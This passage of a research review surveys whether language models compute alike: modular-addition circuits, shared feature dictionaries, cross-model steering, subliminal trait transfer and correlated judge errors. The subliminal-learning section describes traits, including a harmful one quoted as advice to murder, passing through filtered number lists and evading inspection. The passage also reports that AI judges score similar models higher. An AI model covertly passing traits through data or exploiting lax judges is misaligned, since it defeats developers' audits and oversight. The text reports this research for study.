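The right answer scores 1, but on a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high. If n is 59 and f is 1, the answers on either side of the right one score 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies and add up the scores. On a circle with a frequency of 10, those two neighbours score only 0.48, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are six places away from the right one. Adding the scores from the two circles widens the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.006 to 0.20. McCracken and colleagues proved, for an idealised network, that the number of frequencies needed for a wide gap grows only with the logarithm of n.

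### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described a second procedure in networks that had learned the same task. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then average the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. Its angle is halfway between those of the two numbers, so doubling it gives the angle of the sum.

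The table follows four sums that all come to 2 on a clock face. The distances are fractions of the circle's radius.

| Sum | Clock: position after adding | Pizza: position after averaging | Pizza: direction after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 5 | 2 o'clock, on the rim | 7 o'clock, 0.50 from the centre | 2 o'clock |
| 8 + 6 | 2 o'clock, on the rim | 7 o'clock, 0.87 from the centre | 2 o'clock |
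| 11 + 3 | 2 o'clock, on the rim | 1 o'clock, 0.50 from the centre | 2 o'clock |
| 10 + 4 | 2 o'clock, on the rim | At the centre | None |

The distance from the centre also affects the final scores. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

score(c) = |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

For 10 + 4, the first factor is 0, so this circle cannot distinguish between answers and the network has to rely on its other circles. The clock's scores have no such factor. Both kinds of network can get every sum right, but an observer can tell them apart from their scores.

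A network's design influences which procedure it learns. The clock procedure has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. Networks tend to learn the pizza when their attention gives every token the same fixed weight, and the clock when they can adjust their attention. McCracken and colleagues note that a single network can contain both.

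### One algorithm or two

An earlier claim of universality had already failed. According to McCracken and colleagues, researchers had proposed that networks use one rotation-like method both for modular addition and for combining permutations (reorderings of a list). Another team then analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different method, which sorts the possible answers into groups.

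McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, the pizza and the sorting method are all versions of a more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. On a clock face, for example, some units in a network might respond when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3 (2, 5, 8 or 11), and others when it leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 4 (2, 6 or 10). Only 2 is in both groups, so the answer must be 2. A prime number such as 59 has no exact groups of this kind, so each unit instead responds to numbers that lie close together on its own circle. Combining several of these looser groups still leaves one best answer.

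To test the theory, the researchers replaced the units of trained networks with the smooth waves it predicts. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings, in networks with one to four layers. The later layers of deeper transformers needed an additional kind of wave.

A description can be so general that it only restates the task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) suggests that the clock, the pizza and some related networks all compute the same map, from pairs of numbers to a circle, through different intermediate steps. But any network that puts numbers on a circle and adds them correctly must compute that map. The algorithm of McCracken and colleagues is more informative because it excludes other ways of getting the right answers, such as memorising all the sums. They also found, but could not explain, that networks with a single hidden layer and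 no trainable embeddings learn about n/2 frequencies, while the other networks learn only a handful.

Whether the clock and the pizza count as the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of description. Predicting which sums a network will answer with the lowest confidence requires knowing which of the two it uses. But the abstract algorithm is enough to explain why both kinds of network can add numbers that did not appear together in training.

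Strong universality fails at both levels. With n = 59, the nearest neighbours of 20 are 19 and 21 on a circle with a frequency of 1, but 14 and 26 on a circle with a frequency of 10. No rotation or other linear map turns one circle into the other, although networks that use them may follow the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues could line up units with different frequencies only by renumbering the inputs.

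### Neurons that recur

Nobody can yet take a whole language model apart in this way, so researchers usually look for matching parts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons (single units of an MLP layer) across the models over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning that a neuron in another model consistently responded to the same inputs. Most of these had a clear role, such as switching off attention heads, changing the certainty of the model's next-token prediction, or making a particular set of tokens more or less likely.

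The low figure doesn't prove that the models computed differently, because each training run may divide the same job among several neurons in its own way, as the ten Pythia runs may have done with attention heads. Models can also share larger patterns while differing in the details. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how small language models trained from four random seeds came to group different kinds of token. The maps had very similar overall shapes, but a cluster of spacing tokens went through a particular stage of development in only two of the four models.

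### One dictionary for several models

If the jobs are spread over many neurons, comparing neurons one by one will miss them. Sparse autoencoders, which Wenzel used to compress hidden states, look for features in the combined activity instead. They approximate each hidden state h as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature in a large dictionary, and each a is that feature's strength. Only a small, fixed number of strengths can be above zero for any token. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sum comes close to the original hidden state.

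Researchers first compared models by training a separate autoencoder for each and pairing features that were active on the same tokens. But as Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) explain in *SharedSAE*, autoencoders trained from different seeds learn mostly different features even when they are trained on the same model. When a feature in one model has no match in another, the cause may therefore be the autoencoders rather than a difference between the models.

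A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several models at once, so features don't have to be paired across models. All the models read the same text, and each feature has a direction in every model. The method can create agreement that isn't in the models, because some versions add up the models' scores for each feature and then activate the same features in all of them. Ognev and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an earlier shared dictionary called SPARC. Its features accounted for 63% of the variation in Gemma's hidden states when they were chosen using four models' combined scores, but only 25% when they were chosen using Gemma's scores alone.

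Researchers trained a shared dictionary of features on four models of about a billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Half the time during training, one randomly chosen model selected the features, so that each model learned to select them alone. When each model selected its own features, the dictionary accounted for 80.3% of the variation in hidden states, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Each model selected 128 features per token, and on average about 59 were the same in all four. The strength of a typical feature had a correlation of 0.785 between models.

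Two models can share a feature that is active in the same cases but use it differently. Scores for how much each feature affects a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues conclude that models differ partly in how they compute with the features they share.

Training had also rewarded some of the agreement the researchers measured. As a further check, they froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only the parts that translate a new model's hidden states into and out of the features. One of these, the hybrid model Qwen3.5-2B, uses linear attention in three of every four blocks. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. The frozen dictionary described Qwen3.5-2B's hidden states 97% as well as a dedicated autoencoder, and about 60 of the 128 features per token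 still coincided across all five models.

This is encouraging evidence that changing the architecture need not produce an unrelated set of features. But the hybrid still has ordinary attention in a quarter of its blocks, and its translator had learned to predict the features the other models picked. The result should also be compared with an untrained baseline, as should similarity scores between language models. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

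### Neurons or learned features

These comparisons assume that learned features are the right parts to compare. The usual argument for using features instead of neurons is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found that 82% of learned features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron, and that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons.

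Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, defend the neuron as a unit of analysis. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. The researchers examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these copies accounted for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

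They also trained transcoders on one model from different seeds and argue that only features that copy neurons recur reliably. Their counts support a slightly weaker claim, that these copies are far more likely to recur than other features. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those were copies. In a dictionary of a million, 22,000 had a match, but only 10,500 of those were copies. About nine in ten copies in the larger dictionary recurred, compared with roughly one in a hundred of the other features.

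Learned features captured narrow concepts better than neurons did. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. Copies of neurons were also rare in early layers. The better unit may therefore depend on the layer and on how specific the concept is. The choice of unit also affects estimates of universality. If a feature disappears when researchers retrain the tool on the same model, its absence from a second model doesn't show that the two models differ.

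### Moving a concept from one model to another

Intervention is a stronger test than matching. Researchers find a direction for a concept in one model, convert it with a linear map and add it to another model's hidden states, which is called steering. They then check whether the second model's behaviour changes as expected.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this with 11 models from five families, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion weights and formed 110 ordered pairs. One of their directions makes a model decline requests, even harmless ones. It is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Another scores candidate answers by how likely they are to be correct. To measure success, they compared the effect of the converted direction with that of the receiver's own:

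recovery = (E(converted) − E(none)) / (E(own) − E(none))

Suppose the receiver declines no harmless requests without steering, 80% when steered with its own direction, and 60% when steered with the converted one. Recovery is then 60/80, or 75%. The table gives the average recovery for maps fitted on three kinds of text.

| Direction | School mathematics only | Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions plus relevant prompts |
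|---|---|---|---|
| Declining requests | 2% | 54% | 102% |
| Correct answers, science questions | −66% | 16% | 88% |
| Correct answers, common misconceptions | 15% | 77% | 98% |

The researchers attribute the differences to what the texts used to fit the map cover. Mathematics problems hardly vary in how harmful they are, so fitting a map on them doesn't determine how it should translate differences in harmfulness. Coverage also depends on the form of the text. The ordinary questions included 600 from the science test, but without candidate answers, so they didn't cover the direction for correct answers, which depends on a question and an answer together.

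The 102% follows largely from how the researchers fitted the map. They used harmful and harmless requests from both models, so the map learned to convert the difference between the two kinds of request in one model into the same difference in the other, which is the receiver's own direction. The 54% is better evidence that the models correspond, because the researchers fitted that map on ordinary questions, and random directions recovered at most 1%. With the relevant prompts added, recovery was the same within model families as across them.

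Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested separately how well directions for reading a concept and directions for changing it transfer between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text and compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. Converted probes for truthfulness or sentiment kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Converted steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the standards the researchers had set in advance, and the maps fitted the concept texts poorly, which may explain part of the loss. Still, the pattern fits the shared dictionary results, in which features were more similar across models in when they were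 active than in their effects.

The form of the map matters for strong universality because a rotation, unlike a general linear map, preserves all lengths and angles. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotations on directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then used it to convert the directions for 300 other words and steer the receiving model with them. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they checked whether each converted direction had the same side effects as the receiving model's own direction for that word. In late layers, the correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.72, or 92% of the 0.78 that the best linear map achieved.

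This is the best evidence here for strong universality, but it covers only single words, and all the models had learned how those words relate from human text. The rotation worked much less well with image classifiers that had never trained on text. A direction converted into a classifier had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and one converted the other way had 20%.

### Where transfer fails

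Steering results are hard to interpret without controls. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Syed in which a direction for misaligned behaviour was transferred across four model families. It changed the receiving models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered pairs of models, in which converted directions succeeded in 71.0% of cases, the receivers' own directions in 68.0% and the baseline in 65.7%. The advantage of the converted directions was not statistically significant, and the high baseline makes any real transfer hard to detect.

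Some concepts transfer between models better than others. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that converted directions could make a model answer in another language, but worked better for common languages than for rare ones. It also reports weaker results for directions for following format instructions. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), a model's own directions were usually more effective than converted ones.

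*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that the best layers for intervention also differ substantially from model to model. It switched models in four families between English and Chinese, using separate directions for each. The method worked in all four families, but some models responded well only in a narrow range of layers, while others responded across much of the network.

A successful transfer does not show that two models compute in the same way. The clock and the pizza, for example, both begin by placing numbers on a circle. If they use the same frequency, a rotation could carry the point for 5 from one network to the other and change the sum correctly. The same test would fail halfway through the computation, where the pizza puts the midpoints for 8 + 6 and 11 + 3 on opposite sides of the centre, while the clock puts both sums at 2. A linear map keeps opposite points opposite,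 so it could not send both midpoints to 2.

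## How traits pass between models through unrelated data

To steer one model with another's direction, researchers have to pick a concept and convert its direction, but a trait can also pass between models without anyone choosing it. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, which is called distillation. Sometimes the student acquires a trait of the teacher's that has no visible connection to that output. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

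In ordinary imitation, a student model trained on rude replies becomes rude, and the rudeness is visible in the training data. In subliminal learning, the student can acquire a trait from data that doesn't display it, such as lists of numbers. The teacher doesn't intend to pass the trait on, and the student doesn't decode a hidden message. Training on the numbers changes the student's weights, whereas merely reading them seems to have no such effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the trait was not revealed when Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the data, or when they gave a model the data as examples in its prompt.

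### The owl experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as owls, and to think about it all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
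4. They train the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Harmful traits can pass in the same way. One student advised someone who had had enough of their husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", a quote Live Science used as the title of its article.

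Skills and conditional habits can pass too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers it picked.

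### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher model and a student model that start from the same weights. According to the restatement in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), a small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

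Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small changes in the weights on the model's output for some input. The teacher's output for that input then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, one step of size η changes the student's weights by

δ = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

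δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's new trait has no effect on this output. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) show in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* that the squared distance between the two models changes by ‖δ‖² − 2δ · Δ, so when the overlap is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher.

In a toy case, a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is w₁, and the number it outputs is w₁ + w₂. Training on owls moves the teacher to (1, 0), which also raises its output from 0 to 1. The student trains only to output 1. Both weights affect the output equally, so training changes them equally, and the student ends at (0.5, 0.5) with half the teacher's liking for owls. In an unrelated model, the output might be w₂ − w₁. Training that model to output 1 moves it to (−0.5, 0.5),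 so its liking for owls falls.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Besides its ten digit outputs, the network has a few extra outputs, which the teacher's training ignores. The student is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it then recognises digits well above chance. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which this worked only when both networks had the same starting weights.

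The theorem covers a single small training step, whereas real training takes many. Madl adds that it shows whether a trait can pass, but not how much of it will. The theorem also doesn't establish whether traits can pass between models that start from different weights. For a language model, the relevant starting weights are those the base model has after pretraining, its main training on text, not the random weights it had before that.

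The first experiments suggested that a shared base model was necessary for transfer. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result when they trained a Nemotron model on the answers of a Qwen teacher that could count letters. The student scored 9.5% at counting letters, compared with 9.3% for a control whose teacher lacked the skill. Nemotron could have learned the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

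*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, as an exception, that traits can transfer across models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. But filtered prose can still contain hints of a trait that a list of numbers can't.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that one model can pass preferences to another through numbers even when the two have different base weights. They used 160-million-weight versions of Pythia that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They also used versions of OLMo with about a billion weights each, and some of these versions had trained on different collections of text.

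The researchers trained each teacher to prefer an animal, had it generate numbers, and trained students on the filtered numbers. Each student had a matched control, which trained on numbers from a model without the preference. They then measured the probability that each model named the animal when asked about preferences. After repeating this with many training settings, they counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. The table shows gains for only those students, in percentage points over the matched control.

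| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same random start, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
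| OLMo, different random start, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance is a poor explanation for these counts. Among Pythia pairs that differed in both respects, 5,010 students beat every control. In the researchers' simulations of chance, that number exceeded 586 only 5% of the time.

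A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it still makes a large difference. In Pythia, the median gain was 35.3 points with the same model and 0.8 when both the random start and the data order differed. Even the 0.8 overstates the gain, because it excludes the four in five students that failed to beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that made the students worse at predicting text. OLMo students got only slightly worse at this, and their median gains were closer together, at 9.6 points with the same model and 2.5 with different ones. These were all small models that had not been trained as assistants, and the traits were simple preferences, so the result doesn't contradict the failure to pass letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron.

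Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal comes from the frequency of each number. They counted the first numbers in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. When the teacher and student were the same model, these lists preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. In earlier work on larger assistant models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its replies had removed most of the effect. The signal seems to lie partly in the frequencies of the numbers and partly in their order, and the proportions vary from model to model.

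In other experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. These results are weaker evidence of transfer through unrelated data, because the probabilities include those for animal names. In a related test with two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger once the researchers left those names out.

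### A direction learned from its side effects

A study from June 2026 helps to explain why transfer is weaker between different models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a single direction in its hidden states. They measured one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

v(teacher) = average of [h with the owl instruction − h with a neutral one]

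v(student) = average of [h after training − h before training]

The two vectors came to point in similar directions as the student trained. To test whether the vectors mattered, the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher generated numbers, but kept the instruction. Its students acquired almost none of the preference. When the researchers instead removed the instruction and added the vector, students did acquire it. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of its preference.

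On this account, the owl vector makes the model favour owls and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. Filtering removes any mention of owls but leaves the changes in the numbers. A student can predict those numbers better by shifting its hidden states along the same vector. It then favours owls when someone asks about animals.

Another model may have a direction for owls, but that direction will probably affect its choice of numbers differently. Blank and colleagues checked this with a Qwen and an OLMo model. A trait's vector usually lowered a model's loss on output that the model itself had produced with that trait. But OLMo's vectors raised its loss on Qwen's numbers, so training OLMo on those numbers would tend not to install the vector.

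Hadley and Gultepe provide separate evidence that accidental details of a model carry the signal. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it.

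Strong subliminal learning is therefore evidence that two models share accidental details, probably because they have a common ancestor. It doesn't show that models in general work alike. The weaker transfer between Pythia and OLMo suggests that some links between animals and numbers recur in separately trained models. These links may come from associations in human text that both models learned. Tang and colleagues' frequency figures are for same-model pairs, so they don't show whether this explanation is right.

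The steering account is also incomplete. Hadley and Gultepe found signs that students had learned a matching vector when the teachers were steered directly, but not when the teachers were given a preference through an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to imitate a small random network, a skill that no simple instruction could produce. A subliminal student accounted for 38% of the variation in that network's outputs, and the best single steering vector accounted for 39%. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the student accounted for 29% and the vector for 11%, so the student had learned something that one vector added at a single layer could not reproduce.

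### From numbers to pictures

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) that training on numbers can change the pictures a system generates. They used Qwen3-VL, which processes text and images. Teacher models told to love an animal, a colour or a style each generated 100,000 number sequences, and student copies of the model trained on them. In 53 of 56 students, hidden states for unrelated images moved towards those for images of the teacher's trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between images of the trait and images of other animals or colours.

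The same model is also the text encoder of Qwen-Image, the part that turns a request into hidden states for the image generator. The researchers replaced the encoder with a student and left the generator unchanged. When the student's teacher favoured cats, the share of cat pictures for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." rose by 8.9 percentage points. Colours and styles hardly changed.

The difference seems to depend on how the generator processes a prompt. Training added a roughly constant vector to every token. A small shift across the whole prompt can change which animal appears, but the colour of a dress depends mainly on the hidden state at the word "dress".

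Students often picked up the concept more than the teacher's attitude to it. Students whose teachers hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The results extend subliminal learning from text to images, but they don't show that it works between different base models, because every teacher and student was a version of Qwen3-VL.

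### What an inspector could find

Someone who inspected the training data would see correctly formatted numbers and no mention of owls. With access to the base model, they could generate more lists and compare how often each number appears. In Pythia, this comparison might reveal that something had changed, but not that the change concerned owls. Hadley and Gultepe found a more specific clue in the gradients, which show how training on the data would change the model. For steered teachers, these gradients correlated with the steering vector. An inspector would still need the base model and some idea of which vectors to compare.

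The student's weights can reveal more. For each of 12,688 English words, Amjith and colleagues measured how strongly training had changed the student's weights along the direction that represents that word in the base model. The teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the cat students, the top word was "kitten". The method requires neither the numbers nor any answers from the student, but it does require the weights from before and after training, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. The traits tested were also simple enough to name in a word. Madl found that the right check depends on where in the network a trait is carried, and that some conditional behaviours went undetected by every check tried.

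Questioning the student can also fail to reveal a trait. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard system prompt in place. In one set-up, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty. These experiments usually train a small add-on rather than all of a model's weights. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect vanished, though Tang and colleagues did observe it with full training in Pythia.

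An inspector may also ask about the wrong trait. In Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 comparisons where teacher and student shared a base model, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

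## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Most of the comparisons so far required access to hidden states or weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Mistakes are easier to study, because anyone who can ask two models the same questions can see where both go wrong.

Shared mistakes also reveal more than shared right answers do. Two competent models will both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, however they work, because it is the capital. If both answer Sydney, either they agree by chance or something led both to the same wrong answer.

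### Agreement beyond chance

Accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they are right or wrong together 82% of the time. If the observed figure is 90%, chance-adjusted agreement compares the excess with the largest excess possible:

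(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A score of 0 means the models coincide no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always coincide. Here both models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, which is half of each model's errors.

This calculation treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that treats them as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option:

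observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o)

chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right option. With four options and models that are always certain, chance agreement in the example is 0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.813. CAPA is 0.46 if the models pick the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, and 0.20 if they never do.

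The probabilities matter in close cases. If one model assigns 51% and 49% to two options and another assigns 49% and 51%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. CAPA gives them an observed agreement of 0.50 on that question, while comparing only their top answers would give 0.

Neither measure adjusts for questions that are hard for every model, so two unrelated models that both miss obscure facts will score above 0. Guessing habits can also raise the score, because two models that choose A when unsure will share wrong answers even if they have no misconception in common. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, though this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

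### Judges, students and capability

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used CAPA to measure how similar the models were on multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

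Some of that correlation arises because better models deserve higher scores and are also more similar to capable judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each of the nine judges.

The higher scores may be another effect of shared mistakes rather than favouritism by the judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. It also cannot give credit for a right answer that it believes is wrong.

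Evidence on whether AI judges favour their own model or its family is more mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers, and each ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model. It cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. It also cites a study in which judges scored models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher.

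Differences between models can be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the larger model gained more when the two models' mistakes had differed more beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. On average, the larger models began at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points, finishing 3.3 points above the smaller ones. They learned some things from the smaller models that they would otherwise have missed. On questions that the smaller model got right but the larger model got wrong even when trained on the true answers, the larger model was right 42.2% of the time when trained on the smaller model's answers.

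Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key could produce such a trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of every 100 questions, and good models are marked wrong on those questions for giving the true answer. Those 4 questions make up 10% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but 40% of the errors of one that scores 90%. The measured overlap would rise with scores even if the models' real mistakes were unrelated. This probably explains little of the trend Goel and colleagues found, because many of their models still failed a large share of the questions.

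### Later measurements

In a separate study, Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model. When two models from a set of 71 both answered a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random.

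Newer models still fail on some of the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures because some models will guess correctly. When the answer options were shown, at least one model correctly answered each question in a set of 79 science questions. When the options were removed, every model failed the same ten. These counts don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers.

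In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

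k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. Shared difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. But an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and in about half of the unanimous errors, the models labeled something a contradiction when most people did not. The models may have all applied a looser standard for what counts as a contradiction.

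Choosing models from different companies helps only modestly. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a broad set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

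p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces the rate of shared errors to 6.8%. In experiments with probes, which read a verdict from a model's hidden states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same 0.10, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the rate of shared errors rose slightly.

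### Alike without a right answer

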